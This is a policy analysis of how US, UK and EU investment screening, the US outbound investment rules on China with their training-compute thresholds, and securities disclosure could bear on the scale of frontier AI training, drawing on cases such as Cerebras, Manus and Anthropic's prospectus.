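Section 721 allows the committee to impose terms that mitigate a security risk arising "as a result of the covered transaction". That wording is the main legal obstacle to a cap on training. If a developer would train the same model with or without the foreign investor, the model's risks don't result from the deal. Even if the investor's money made the run larger, the committee could usually remove the risk the investor poses by taking away its board seat or its access to technical information, without changing the run.

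The factors that the committee weighs, including a deal's effect on American technological leadership, would also make it hard to defend a cap on the training of a leading American developer.

The list of factors, however, ends with any others that the President or the committee considers appropriate, and the courts defer heavily to the President in this area. In *Ralls v. CFIUS* (2014), a case about a Chinese-owned company's wind farms, a federal appeals court held that the company had a right to see the unclassified evidence against it and to answer it. The court did not claim any power to review the President's judgement of the risk. Mitigation agreements are also negotiated, so a developer that wanted the money badly enough might accept a cap, and nobody else would have an obvious reason to sue.

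One recent agreement went well beyond protecting secrets. President Biden prohibited the Japanese company Nippon Steel from buying US Steel in January 2025, President Trump ordered a new review, and an agreement in June committed Nippon to invest about $11 billion in US Steel by 2028. The government also holds a special share that lets it veto cuts to that spending. If an agreement can set a minimum for a company's investment, it might also set a maximum. But Nippon was buying the whole company, and the government feared that it would close American mills, so the risk came from the buyer. The closest parallel in AI would be a foreign takeover of a frontier developer, and the government would probably worry that the new owner would train too little in the United States.

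Safety tests are easier to fit within the law, provided they concern the investor. The terms that CFIUS imposed in 2025 included separate computer networks, independent audits, limits on who may see certain technology, and notice to the government before some business decisions. A test of whether an investor's staff could copy a model's weights would be similar to these terms. A requirement to test every new model for its ability to help someone build a biological weapon would not fit, because that danger doesn't depend on who owns the shares.

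Even a lawful cap would bind only a developer that accepted foreign investment on those terms. Seven deals in 2025 ended without acceptable terms, and a developer with as many willing investors as Anthropic could turn one investor away with little loss.

### The America First Investment Policy

Current policy makes broad conditions less likely. President Trump's America First Investment Policy, a February 2025 memorandum, called for mitigation agreements to consist of concrete actions that a company can finish within a set time. A one-off security test would meet that standard, unlike a permanent limit on training compute.

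The memorandum also promises faster review for investors from allied countries, on condition that they keep their distance from America's adversaries, above all China. This condition influences investors but not developers. It gives a Gulf fund that wants quick approval a reason to cut its ties with Chinese companies, but no reason to be concerned with the size of a developer's training runs. The same policy welcomes passive investment from all foreign investors, as long as they get no governance rights and no access to non-public technology. However, the administration said it would seek more power over foreign investment in new facilities, especially where adversaries could gain access to American AI talent.

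The Treasury started the Known Investor pilot in 2025 to speed up reviews. It collects detailed information from regular foreign investors before they have a deal to file, so that CFIUS doesn't have to start from scratch each time. The programme will probably open to the public in early 2027, according to an alert on Mondaq.

Lawyers disagree about whether the policy has changed the committee's decisions. The National Law Review links it to the fall in the share of notices cleared under agreements, from 23% in 2022 and 21% in 2023 to 9.6% in 2024 and about 7% in 2025. Morgan Lewis finds no significant connection between the policy and case outcomes, and Fenwick's *CFIUS 2025 Annual Report* concludes that it has not yet meaningfully changed the committee's practice.

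The timing supports the sceptics, since most of the fall came between 2023 and 2024, before Trump took office. The fall from 2024 to 2025 is also smaller than it looks, because the 2024 figure leaves out refiled notices and the 2025 figure includes them. Without the 37 notices that parties refiled within 2025, that year's 15 agreements come to 8.8% of notices, slightly below the 9.6% for 2024.

### Gulf money in American AI developers

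Gulf state funds are the obvious test of CFIUS's reach. MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment company, owns stakes in Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI, and Qatar's sovereign fund, QIA, has invested in Anthropic and xAI, according to Semafor's *UAE ups pre-IPO stake in Anthropic* (2026). The AI company G42 and the sovereign fund Mubadala launched MGX in 2024. MGX's chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, is the national security adviser of the United Arab Emirates (UAE). Anthropic at first refused Gulf money on national security and moral grounds but later accepted it.

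*Anthropic Says We Must Stop Authoritarian AI* (Biddle, 2026) criticises Anthropic for warning against authoritarian AI while an authoritarian government owns part of the company. The criticism raises a fair question about Anthropic's consistency, but CFIUS has to answer a different one, which depends heavily on the rights that come with the shares. Semafor reports the ownership stakes without mentioning any such rights.

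If the funds hold ordinary minority stakes with no board seat, board observer or access to technical information, CFIUS probably has no power over the investments, however large they are. A single observer seat would give it that power, provided the developer counts as a business with critical technology or sensitive data. Filing would still be voluntary unless the technology needed an export licence for the UAE or Qatar. The filing rule for state-owned investors almost certainly doesn't apply, since neither fund is likely to own a quarter of any of these companies.

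Outsiders also cannot easily find out whether the committee reviewed the investments, because the law requires it to keep even the existence of a filing confidential. According to its statistics, UAE investors made 24 filings in 2025, eight of which involved companies with critical technology, and any of these could have been MGX's.

The Qatari figures are more informative because they are so small. Qatari investors filed only once in 2025, a declaration about a company with critical technology. It may have covered QIA's investment in Anthropic's funding round that September. If not, either QIA's purchase did not go to the committee that year or the committee recorded it under another country, for instance because QIA bought through a company registered elsewhere.

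When xAI merged with SpaceX, shares in an AI developer became shares in a company that launches military satellites. A Gulf investor with a say in that company would worry the committee a good deal, mainly because of the satellites.

CFIUS can review even less of the Gulf money that goes into data centres. MGX was one of the first equity investors in Stargate, the data-centre venture that OpenAI announced in January 2025. The committee can review a joint venture if an American partner contributes an existing business and a foreign partner could gain control of it. A venture that builds new sites with new money may involve no existing business for the committee to review.

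### G42 and Cerebras

The committee did hold up one Gulf investment in AI, apparently for longer than expected. G42 agreed to put $335 million into Cerebras, a California company that makes AI chips, competes with Nvidia and was preparing to list its shares. BNN Bloomberg's *Cerebras IPO further delayed as U.S. national security review drags on* (2025), a Reuters report, describes how the listing was delayed for months during the review.

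Lawyers told Reuters that G42's past ties to the Chinese company Huawei made approval politically risky. The new administration had also left important posts unfilled, including the Treasury post that oversees CFIUS, and career staff were reluctant to clear a sensitive deal without political cover. These reasons were unrelated to how much computing Cerebras's chips would make possible.

Cerebras and G42 had meanwhile changed the terms so that G42 would receive non-voting shares, and argued that CFIUS no longer had jurisdiction. At the end of March 2025, Cerebras announced that CFIUS had cleared the investment. In the autumn it raised $1.1 billion from private investors, and a few days later it withdrew its application to list its shares.

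A review of one foreign investor, G42, delayed Cerebras's much larger sale of shares to the public because stock market buyers didn't want to take on the uncertainty. This effect was stronger than the law provides for. It depended on Cerebras being about to list and on G42 being a large customer as well as an investor. It also faded quickly once private investors proved willing to pay.

### Export controls on two Anthropic models

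In June 2026 the Commerce Department restricted two of Anthropic's newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Fortune (2026) reported that the department had barred foreign nationals from using them and that Anthropic had taken both offline. According to Mint's *Anthropic warns government views of its AI could affect business*, Anthropic's prospectus describes worldwide export restrictions, which the department later lifted.

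Depending on how the department imposed them, these restrictions could have required Anthropic's foreign investors to file with CFIUS, because the definition of critical technology is based largely on export controls. It covers items that the export control list restricts for reasons such as national security or regional stability, and items that the government has formally identified as emerging or foundational technology. A new entry on the list would probably have made the models critical technology. The department can also notify a single company by letter that it needs a licence for particular exports. Such a letter doesn't by itself add anything to the list, so it probably would not have changed Anthropic's duties under the CFIUS rules.

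The timing made the question less important. Investors agreed to the $65 billion round in May, before the restrictions began, and the restrictions had ended by the time Anthropic filed its public prospectus in October. Only a foreign investor who agreed to take a board seat or technical access while the restrictions were in force would have faced the problem. The effect would be much larger if the department ever restricted models by adding them to the list permanently. Every later foreign investor who wanted such rights and came from a country subject to the licence requirement would have to file. Investors who wanted only shares could still buy them.

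Anthropic's listing has made buying shares even easier. Since November, any foreign fund has been able to build up a small holding on the stock exchange without negotiating with the company, and normally CFIUS has nothing to review.

### The United Kingdom and the European Union

Unlike the American system, Britain's National Security and Investment Act 2021 applies to domestic investors as well as foreign ones. An investor must notify the government before its shares or votes pass 25%, 50% or 75% in a company that works in any of 17 sensitive areas, including AI. If it doesn't, the deal is void. Ministers can also review other deals that give an investor material influence over a company's policy, which can happen with a stake well below 25%.

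The British government could therefore use this power on a domestic investor in an AI company, which CFIUS could not do. But the Act applies only to acquisitions. Google DeepMind, the largest AI developer in Britain, has belonged to Google since 2014, and Alphabet can pay for DeepMind's training runs without buying any more of the company. Ministers may impose only conditions that they reasonably consider necessary and proportionate to a risk from the acquisition, so a cap on training would face much the same objection as in the United States.

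Britain's 2021 regulations define AI by what a system does, covering work on AI used for identifying or tracking objects, people or events, for advanced robotics and for cyber security. The definition would probably cover a company that trains general models, since such models can recognise images and find flaws in software, but it also covers a small firm that makes number-plate cameras. In July 2025 the government consulted on changes to the list of sectors, including a clearer definition of AI that would exclude companies that merely use it.

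In the European Union, national governments decide whether to block an investment. A 2019 EU regulation set up a system for sharing information between them and the European Commission. It names AI among the technologies that governments may consider. It doesn't oblige any country to screen investments, and it doesn't cover purely financial holdings.

In December 2025, negotiators from the European Parliament and the Council, which represents member governments, agreed on a replacement for the EU's investment screening regulation. It would require every member state to screen foreign investment in at least a common set of sectors, including AI, semiconductors and quantum technology. It would also cover foreign investors who buy through a subsidiary inside the EU. Each country would still make the final decision on investments. These duties start 18 months after the new regulation enters into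 force, so they can't apply before mid-2027.

| | United States | United Kingdom | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whose investments | Foreign investors | Any investor | Investors from outside the EU |
| Lowest stake covered | Any, if it brings certain rights | Material influence, or 25% for compulsory notice | Set by each country |
| How AI comes in | Through export control, infrastructure or data | Named sector, defined by use | Named technology, with compulsory screening under the new rules |
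| Who decides | The committee, then the President | Ministers | National governments |
| Trigger based on training compute | None | None | None |

Large investments in AI developers could fall below the European thresholds for review. In September 2025 the Dutch chip-equipment maker ASML paid €1.3 billion for about 11% of Mistral, a French AI developer. EU screening rules did not apply because ASML is an EU company. A non-EU buyer of the same stake would still have been below the 25% at which France begins to review minority stakes in unlisted companies, even though AI is on the French list of critical technologies.

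The EU's threshold for training compute is in the AI Act rather than its investment screening law. Under the Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP is presumed to pose systemic risk, and its developer must test it and reduce the risks. A screening authority could use that figure to decide which AI investments to examine more closely, but it could still act only when a foreigner bought into a European company. The AI Act's duties apply to any developer that puts such a model on the European market, whoever paid for the training.

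## Limits on investment abroad: the 2024 US rules and their proposed replacement

CFIUS reviews foreign investment in American companies. A separate US Treasury programme restricts American investment in Chinese companies that work on AI, advanced chips or quantum technology. President Biden ordered it in August 2023, and Treasury published the regulations in November 2024 as Part 850 of Title 31 of the Code of Federal Regulations. They have applied since 2 January 2025.

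Lawyers nicknamed the programme "reverse CFIUS", a label still used in Skadden's *US Treasury's 'Reverse CFIUS' Authority Is Codified and Some Restrictions Are Clarified* (2026). CFIUS examines individual deals and can clear them, but no official approves outbound investments, so investors must work out for themselves whether the rules ban a deal, require a report or don't apply. In October 2026 Treasury proposed a much wider ban on AI investment that would keep this self-assessment, according to Simpson Thacher's *Treasury Issues Proposed Rule To Implement The COINS Act* (2026).

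The programme covers only companies tied to "countries of concern", which so far means China, including Hong Kong and Macau. Part 850 does not limit how much an American fund can invest in OpenAI or Anthropic, so it does not restrict American developers' own training runs. At most, the rules can make training runs in China smaller or later.

### Who has to comply

The duties fall on US persons, meaning American citizens and permanent residents wherever they live, companies organised under US law and their foreign branches, and anyone in the United States. A US parent must also take all reasonable steps to keep the foreign entities it controls from making investments the rules forbid. A firm counts as a parent if it holds more than half of an entity's votes, or if it runs an investment fund as general partner or adviser. An American venture firm therefore cannot avoid the prohibitions by investing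 through a Hong Kong fund it manages.

The rules also forbid Americans who work for foreign funds to "knowingly direct" an investment that would be illegal for an American firm, so an American partner at a Singaporean fund may have to stay out of the decision.

Under Part 850, the company receiving the money must be a "covered foreign person", which means it has both a tie to China and a role in one of the listed technologies. A company has the tie if it has its headquarters or principal place of business in China, is organised under Chinese law, or is at least half owned by Chinese citizens, companies or state bodies. A holding company elsewhere also counts if it has a stake in a covered Chinese business, or contractual power over one, and depends on such businesses for more than half of its revenue, net income, capital spending or operating costs. Many Chinese start-ups are registered in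 the Cayman Islands and control their operating company by contract, so a test of registration alone would miss them.

### Which deals count

Part 850 covers purchases of shares and claims that can turn into shares, such as convertible notes. It also covers joint ventures, new operations in China and some stakes in foreign investment funds. A loan counts only if it gives the lender something shareholders usually get, such as a share of profits or a board seat, so an ordinary fixed-rate loan is not covered.

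The most important exception is for publicly traded securities. An American can buy a Chinese AI developer's shares on a stock exchange, or hold them through a mutual fund, without telling Treasury. In December 2025 Treasury added seven answers to its guidance on this exception and the new law behind the programme, according to McDermott Will & Schulte's *New guidance on OISP’s publicly traded securities exception and the COINS Act* (2026). Limited partners in funds also qualify for an exception if they commit no more than $2 million or have a contractual promise that the fund won't use their money for covered deals. An investor who obtains rights beyond the usual protections for minority shareholders loses these exceptions.

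The rules apply only if the investor knows the relevant facts, is aware that they are highly probable, or has reason to know them. Before closing a deal, an investor has to make a "reasonable and diligent inquiry", which in practice means questioning the company, getting written assurances, checking databases and following up on warning signs.

An investor who breaks the rules faces a civil penalty of a fixed sum or twice the value of the deal, whichever is greater. The fixed sum was $377,700 in 2025, according to PolicyRisk's *Treasury Inflates Fines for Shady Tech Investments in Risky Nations* (2025). Treasury can also force the investor to sell. Part 850 (reprinted on the website CustomsMobile) allows prosecution of wilful violations, with fines of up to $1 million and prison terms of up to 20 years.

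### The compute thresholds

Part 850 classifies AI investments by the intended use of the company's systems and the amount of computing used to train them. Either criterion can trigger a ban or a duty to notify.

| Treatment of the investment | What the AI system is for | Training compute, in operations |
|---|---|---|
| Banned | Designed exclusively for military, government intelligence or mass-surveillance use, or intended by the company for such use | More than 10²⁵, or more than 10²⁴ if the training data are mainly biological sequences |
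| Investor must notify Treasury within 30 days of closing | Designed for military, intelligence or mass-surveillance use among others, or intended for cyber security, digital forensics, penetration testing or the control of robots | More than 10²³ |
| No duty | Anything else | 10²³ or less |

The law firm Pillsbury lists the compute thresholds for the ban in its summary of the rules, and the lower threshold for notification is in the regulation's definition of a notifiable transaction. The thresholds count integer or floating-point operations, so they are close to the FLOP figures used elsewhere for training compute. Separately, a notifiable deal is banned if the foreign company involved is on certain government blacklists. The Commerce Department put Z.ai on such a list in January 2025.

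The thresholds are low in dollar terms. At mid-range prices, Denain and Wu's formula gives a cost of about $22 million for a training run of 10²⁵ operations and about $225,000 for one of 10²³. Any serious developer of general-purpose models will exceed the lower threshold.

Part 850 is directly relevant to the third condition, that a lever's trigger should track the scale of training. Unlike the American, British and European reviews of incoming investment, it uses training compute, which is how a government would measure a training run.

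In principle the ban could also restrain training. A Chinese start-up that wants American investors has a reason to train its models with fewer than 10²⁵ operations, unless it can find equally good funding elsewhere.

The threshold would not have caught the best-known Chinese model of the time. DeepSeek reported that it trained its V3 model, which it released a week before the rules took effect, on 14.8 trillion tokens (short pieces of text), with 37 billion of the model's parameters active for each token. The usual approximation is six operations per active parameter per token:

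6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations

DeepSeek's training compute was a third of the level at which the ban begins, so by the compute test alone, an American venture fund could have bought a stake in the company and notified Treasury afterwards.

### What an investor can know about the next run

The threshold depends on the models a company has already trained, although an investor's money pays for future ones. If a developer at DeepSeek's level in early 2025 had scaled up its training compute at the trend rate of 5× a year, it would have passed 10²⁵ operations in about eight months. An investor who bought in before then would have helped pay for the model that made further investment in the company illegal.

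For a joint venture or a new operation, the test is what the investor knows the business will do. For an ordinary purchase of shares, the regulation refers to an AI system that "is trained" with more than a given amount of computing, but its definition of development includes design work. An investor who has seen a firm plan for a much larger run therefore can't safely assume that the plan doesn't count.

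Even a firm plan does not determine how many operations a training run will use. Suppose a developer plans to train for 60 days on 8,000 chips, each with a peak speed of 9.89 × 10¹⁴ operations per second. If the chips achieve 15% of peak speed, the run uses 6.2 × 10²⁴ operations and the investor only has to notify Treasury. At 35%, it uses 1.4 × 10²⁵ and the investment is illegal. Both percentages are within Denain and Wu's normal range, and the developer won't know the actual one until the run is well under way. The developer may also extend the run if early results are good. The investor can ask for a written promise to stay under the limit but cannot easily check whether the company kept it.

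Convertible notes give the investor a longer-lasting interest in the size of the developer's training runs, because converting a note into shares is itself a covered transaction. A lender could buy a note from a developer below the threshold, notify Treasury, and then lose the right to convert if the developer's next model passed 10²⁵ operations. Under the current rules, such a lender would probably want a contract that limits the size of the next run, though no such contract has become public.

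### The COINS Act

Until late 2025 the programme was based on Biden's executive order, which any later president could have withdrawn. It gained a statutory basis on 18 December 2025, when President Trump signed the annual defence bill containing the Comprehensive Outbound Investment National Security Act (COINS Act). The act added a new title to the Defense Production Act, which also gives CFIUS its powers.

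The Act requires Treasury to ban some investments and collect notices of others in five sectors: AI, chips, quantum technology, high-performance computing and hypersonic systems (vehicles and weapons that fly at least five times the speed of sound). Treasury may add more sectors. The Act also adds Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Russia and Venezuela under Nicolás Maduro to the list of countries, but China remains the practical target because sanctions already stop most American investment in the first four and Treasury says that the Maduro government no longer exists.

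Treasury has until 13 March 2027 to issue final regulations. Part 850 stays in force until they take effect (HSF Kramer, 2026).

The COINS Act lets Treasury set technical parameters for both banned and notifiable AI technology, so the department could have kept, raised or lowered the thresholds. Treasury chose to drop them, and National Law Review's *US Treasury's COINS Act Proposal Would Broaden AI Investment Prohibitions* (2026) notes that the Act did not require this.

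### The proposed ban on all AI developers

Treasury announced its proposal on 22 October 2026 and published it in the Federal Register four days later, as a new Part 851. It uses "super intelligence" (SI) where Part 850 uses AI, because an executive order of September 2026 requires agencies to use that term in certain documents. The term does not indicate how capable a system is. The proposal would ban covered investment in any covered foreign person that develops an SI system. The definition of an SI system includes software that generates content or makes predictions, and any application, robot or vehicle that runs on such software.

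The proposal also defines "develop" broadly. Holland & Knight's *No Quantum Of Solace* (2026) explains that a company would count as a developer if it "enhances or extends the capability" of someone else's model, for example by building an agent (a program that carries out tasks on its own) on top of it. A parent company could count if it gives an affiliate "high-level oversight, direction, approval, conceptual input, or strategic planning". The proposal excludes a company that uses an off-the-shelf system strictly for internal, non-commercial purposes, even if it customizes the system. A Chinese bank that adapts a bought-in model to sort its own paperwork might qualify for this exception if Treasury accepts that the use is non-commercial, but a company that sells the same tool to other banks would not.

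Part 850 is much narrower here. It applies to companies that build on other people's models only if they make a "substantial modification" to the model itself, according to Steptoe's *Treasury Proposes Expanded Outbound Investment Restrictions Under The COINS Act* (2026).

Treasury gives two reasons for dropping the tests. On compute, it argues that "no single measure, benchmark, or threshold is currently sufficient to distinguish advanced models". A second analysis in the National Law Review (2026) summarises the argument as being that models have improved greatly over the past two years by means other than more training compute. Treasury also says that end uses have become "more challenging to isolate", since the same general model can write advertising copy and sort intelligence reports.

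The first reason is sound if the threshold is meant to identify capable models. DeepSeek's V3 competed with models that had used considerably more computing, and a fixed threshold soon goes out of date. But a count of operations is still the most direct measure of a training run's size, so a government that wanted to limit the scale of training could have kept the threshold and extended it to planned runs. The size of a run matters less for Treasury's stated aim, which is to keep American investment from helping adversaries develop critical technology.

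With the thresholds gone, investors no longer have to estimate how much computing power a developer uses, but they still have to decide which companies count as developers. The other law-firm analysis in the National Law Review (2026) lists the point at which using AI becomes developing it as an open question.

The new rule would change little for large developers, because Part 850 already bans covered investment in any company with a model trained on more than 10²⁵ operations. It would mainly affect companies below that level. Most of them will never train a large model, but a few are start-ups raising money for their first large training run, and the current rules let Americans fund that run if the company's earlier models were small enough. The proposal would prevent this, but it would also cut off American investment in makers of robots, phone apps and self-driving cars. It would also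 remove Chinese start-ups' incentive to keep their models small, since doing so would no longer make them eligible for American money.

### What else would change

The proposal would widen the test of who counts as tied to China. A company could have more than one principal place of business, which could include the place where it does most of its work or the place its managers run it from. Treasury gives the example of a company headquartered in the United States whose chief executive lives in China and mostly runs it from there. An American AI company could fall under the rules in this way, though no leading developer fits the description.

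The new rule would let Americans keep their existing investments but would restrict follow-on investments. A US fund that bought into a Chinese developer in 2023 could not join the next funding round unless it had already signed a binding commitment to do so. Start-ups usually turn to their existing backers first when they raise more money, so this restriction may affect them more than the ban on new investors.

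Under the proposal, listed shares, registered funds and passive fund stakes of up to $2 million stay outside the ban, still on condition that the investor gets no special rights. The proposal adds express exceptions for bank lending and for underwriters, which could hold a company's shares temporarily while they bring it to the stock market. It also adds an exception for deals of up to $50,000, measured over the preceding 12 months, but Holland & Knight notes that this applies only to notifiable deals and so gives no relief for AI.

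The proposed rules would create a new risk for investors in funds, because Treasury says that buying into a fund that already holds a stake in a covered company may count as an indirect investment in that company. The proposed text protects investors if the fund invests in a covered company after they buy in, but Simpson Thacher finds it unclear when buying into an existing portfolio would break the rules.

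The proposed rules would let investors ask Treasury, for the first time, whether a particular deal is banned. Investors could ask only once the deal's terms were in a binding document, and Treasury's answer would not be binding. The proposal would also remove the language on criminal penalties but keep the language on civil penalties.

The proposal was still pending at the end of November 2026, with comments due on 7 December. Treasury had said it particularly welcomed feedback on its approach to AI, including alternatives, so the flat ban may be narrower in the final rule.

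### Three deals under both sets of rules

Three hypothetical deals show where the two regimes differ. In the first, a US venture fund pays $3 million for a 10% stake in a Hangzhou start-up that makes a language-learning app. The app runs on another company's model, which the start-up has not modified. In the second, a US investment firm lends $500 million to a large Beijing AI developer through a convertible note. The developer's biggest model so far took 5 × 10²⁵ operations to train. In the third, a US pension fund buys $200 million of the same developer's shares on the Hong Kong stock exchange and gets no special rights.

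| Deal | Part 850 | Proposed Part 851 |
|---|---|---|
| Venture stake in the app maker, $3 million | Allowed, with no duty to notify | Banned |
| Convertible loan to the developer, $500 million | Banned | Banned |
| Listed shares in the developer, $200 million | Allowed | Allowed |

The proposal changes the outcome only for the app maker, which does not train models. Under Part 850 the venture fund would still have to make some checks, because a notice could be required if the start-up had modified the underlying model and the app helped with penetration testing or controlled a robot. Under Part 851 the app would count as an SI system even if it was harmless.

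The convertible loan would do the most to increase the scale of training. At mid-range prices, $500 million would pay for a run of about 2.2 × 10²⁶ operations, more than four times the developer's largest. Both sets of rules prohibit the loan because the lender could become a shareholder. If the developer's largest model had taken 8 × 10²⁴ operations instead, Part 850 would require only a notice after closing, but Part 851 would still ban the loan.

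The parties could restructure the loan to escape either ban. If a US bank lent the same $500 million at a fixed rate, with no claim on shares or profits and no seat on the board, it would be making an ordinary loan, and the money would buy just as much computing. Alibaba can borrow on those terms like any large company, but a start-up with DeepSeek's revenue would find it much harder, which is why investors in such companies want shares.

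When a pension fund buys listed shares, the developer may receive no money, because the seller is usually another investor. But steady demand keeps up the share price, which lets the developer raise more by selling new shares. Part 851 would also let American underwriters help a Chinese developer list. According to the National Law Review analysis of the COINS Act proposal, the wider ban would probably fall most heavily on venture and other private investments made before a company lists. A Chinese developer that lists early could therefore escape much of the effect.

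A separate US ban covers listed shares, but only those of companies that the government has named for ties to the Chinese military or surveillance industry. SenseTime, which makes face-recognition software and trains its own models, has been on that list since 2021. A government could extend this approach to frontier developers by adding them to such a list, without setting a compute threshold.

American customers can also pay Chinese developers for their models, which neither version of the outbound rules restricts. Holland & Knight cites a November 2026 Reuters report that Treasury and the White House science office had discussed making US companies disclose on their websites when they use Chinese AI models. Disclosure would not stop the payments, but it might deter customers who fear bad publicity.

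### Enforcement so far

Treasury received about 100 notifications in the programme's first 21 months, according to its proposal, *Outbound Investment Security Program Regulations* (2026). The notifications came from venture firms, asset managers, banks and individual entrepreneurs, and covered chips as well as AI. Treasury received about five a month, compared with about 29 a month at CFIUS, which counted 347 filings in 2025.

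The low number could mean that Americans had largely stopped investing in Chinese AI, that they were choosing companies below the thresholds, or that they were failing to report. Treasury says it has been watching for deals that investors should have reported or should not have made.

Treasury announced the first civil penalty under the 2024 rules on 7 October 2026. Amidi, the parent of the Silicon Valley start-up accelerator Plug and Play Tech Center, paid $200,000 over an investment of little more than $90,000. In April 2025, a Chinese fund that Amidi controlled had bought a stake in Noematrix, a Shanghai company that develops AI for robots, without notifying Treasury. Treasury learned of the deal through routine monitoring, not from Amidi, which suggests that it can detect quite small investments.

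The penalty could exceed twice the value of the stake because a fixed maximum applies to small deals. For larger deals the maximum is twice the deal's value, or $1 billion for a $500 million loan, so the deterrent is larger for the big deals that matter most for training. The case gives no evidence on whether Treasury can enforce the compute thresholds, because Noematrix works on robots and the duty to notify probably came from the end-use test.

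### Manus

The result was less clear in the better-known case of Manus, an AI agent that runs on other companies' models. In the spring of 2025 the American venture firm Benchmark led a funding round of about $75 million in its developer, a start-up with Chinese founders. Semafor reported in May 2025 that Treasury was examining the investment. The company later moved its base to Singapore.

Rhodium Group's *Bessent Takes a Big Swing with Outbound Investment Controls* (2026) says that Treasury struggled to justify its review after the move. Treasury has not disclosed the outcome. It fined Amidi in October 2026, its first penalty, so it had not fined Benchmark by then.

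The case was difficult on two points. Manus had not trained a large model of its own, so a lawyer could argue that it did not "develop" an AI system under Part 850. It was also moving away from China, although the legal test is the company's position when the investment closed. The proposal would settle the first point against Benchmark, because it expressly covers products built on other companies' models.

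Rhodium Group thinks the wider test of a company's place of business is probably meant to prevent a repeat of the second difficulty. The test would catch a company that opened an office in Singapore but kept its engineers in Beijing. It would be much less useful against a company that moved its main operations and managers abroad before raising money, unless Chinese owners still controlled it. If the engineers left too, the company's next training run would no longer be clearly Chinese, and Treasury would have to decide whether it still objected.

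### Other governments

No European rule resembles Part 850. In January 2025 the European Commission recommended that member states review their companies' investments outside the EU in AI, semiconductors and quantum technology, going back to 2021, and report their findings by the middle of 2026. The recommendation is not binding and does not ban any investment. Skadden noted in January 2026 that the EU was considering a programme of its own. Until it has one, a French or German fund can make investments in Chinese developers that an American fund can't.

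Rhodium Group expects Washington to press its trading partners to adopt similar limits, partly because American companies complain that the rules put them at a disadvantage. Taiwan has long gone further than the United States, requiring its companies to get official approval before they invest in mainland China.

China has its own controls on the same investments. Since 2021 it has reviewed foreign investments that would give an outsider control over important information technology. Since March 2023 its securities regulator has required companies to file with it when they list abroad, including in Hong Kong. A Chinese developer that wants foreign shareholders therefore needs its own government's acceptance, even where American law allows the purchase. Rhodium Group reports that Beijing is adding to its outbound restrictions while Washington expands its own.

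Beijing has also taken an interest in companies that leave China. Meta agreed to buy Manus in December 2025, and the following month China's Commerce Ministry said it would examine whether the sale complied with Chinese rules on exporting technology and investing abroad. Treasury had questioned an American investment in Manus because of the company's ties to China, and those ties now allowed Beijing to question the sale on which the investment's profit depended.

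## Securities disclosure: what investors, and so governments, learn about training

CFIUS and the outbound rules restrict who may invest in a developer. Securities law mostly leaves that choice to investors, but it requires a company to publish detailed information about itself before raising money from the public. Anyone can read these disclosures, including officials who have no other legal right to information from the company. Because the law exists to protect investors, a developer has to discuss its training only where training affects the value of its shares.

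### What a listed company has to publish

Under the Securities Act of 1933, a company must register a sale of shares with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) unless an exemption applies. An American company selling shares to the public for the first time does this on Form S-1, and it can't sell any until the registration takes effect, as The Paypers' *Anthropic files S-1 with US SEC for proposed Nasdaq IPO* explains. Most of the form is the prospectus. An SEC rulebook called Regulation S-K lists what it must cover, including:

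- the main risks of buying the shares
- trends and uncertainties that managers know about, and large cash commitments
- significant legal proceedings
- contracts on which the business substantially depends, with copies attached

Most of these duties cover only material information. Under the Supreme Court's 1976 definition, a fact is material if there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable shareholder would consider it important. For events that may never happen, courts consider both how likely the event is and how large its effect on the company would be.

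SEC staff read a draft and ask for changes, but they don't vouch for the contents. The cover of Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) carries the standard notice that no regulator has "passed upon the accuracy or adequacy" of the prospectus. Companies can also keep their drafts confidential during the review. Anthropic submitted its first draft on 1 June 2026 and published a version on 26 October, so the SEC had a draft almost five months before the public did. The registration took effect on 18 November, according to Anthropic (2026), and trading began the next day.

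A listed company then has to keep reporting. Anthropic's first annual report is due by the end of March 2027, and its quarterly reports are due within 45 days of each quarter's end. It must also report some events, including a material cyberattack, within four business days. The cyberattack rule covers harm to the company's own systems and data, so it would not clearly apply if one of Anthropic's models broke into another company's network. Investors might have to wait for the next quarterly report to learn of it.

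### When a private company has to report

A company that sells shares privately can avoid nearly all of this disclosure. The SEC's Regulation D lets it raise any amount from accredited investors, meaning institutions and wealthy individuals. The company files a short notice, Form D, within 15 days of the first sale. The form includes the amount raised and the number of investors, but no financial statements and almost nothing about what the money is for. Some companies don't file Form D at all, relying instead on a more general exemption in the Securities Act of 1933.

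A private company must start reporting if it has more than $10 million in assets and a class of its shares has 2,000 holders of record, or 500 who are not accredited investors. Every frontier developer passes the asset test, so whether it must report depends on the number of holders. The count excludes employees who received their shares as pay, and an investment vehicle normally counts as one holder regardless of how many people invest through it. A developer worth a trillion dollars can therefore stay private without reporting as long as it keeps the number of holders below these limits.

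Until 2012 the limit was 500 holders of any kind, which helped push Google to list in 2004 and Facebook in 2012. If Congress lowered the limit, or based it on a company's valuation instead of its number of holders, OpenAI would probably have to publish accounts even if it sold no shares to the public.

Outsiders can also learn about a private developer from the listed companies that deal with it. In May 2026 SpaceX revealed in its listing documents that Anthropic had agreed to pay it $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026). Anthropic's prospectus came five months later. Before then, Augment's *Anthropic's S-1* had used that contract, funding announcements and leaked investor materials to reconstruct much of the company's finances. Augment may itself hold Anthropic shares. Larger suppliers reveal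 less. Cape Fear Advisors notes that Google and Amazon reported Anthropic's biggest computing deals only as part of their totals.

### What Anthropic disclosed

The computing contracts are the most concrete part of Anthropic's prospectus. The company names its suppliers, and Kahawatungu's *Anthropic S-1 IPO Filing* adds up the contracts with seven of them to roughly $637 billion. Anthropic also updated its total commitments as it amended the filing. They rose between 2 and 10 November from $895.4 billion to $900.9 billion, the figure reported in Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude's Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026).

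Some of the contracts show when computing capacity will become available. Anthropic will pay SpaceX about $3.1 billion a month once all the capacity is running, which Anthropic expects in December 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*. That would buy about 5 × 10²⁶ to 2.6 × 10²⁷ FLOP a month at the prices in Denain and Wu's formula. The contract doesn't show how much of this will go to training.

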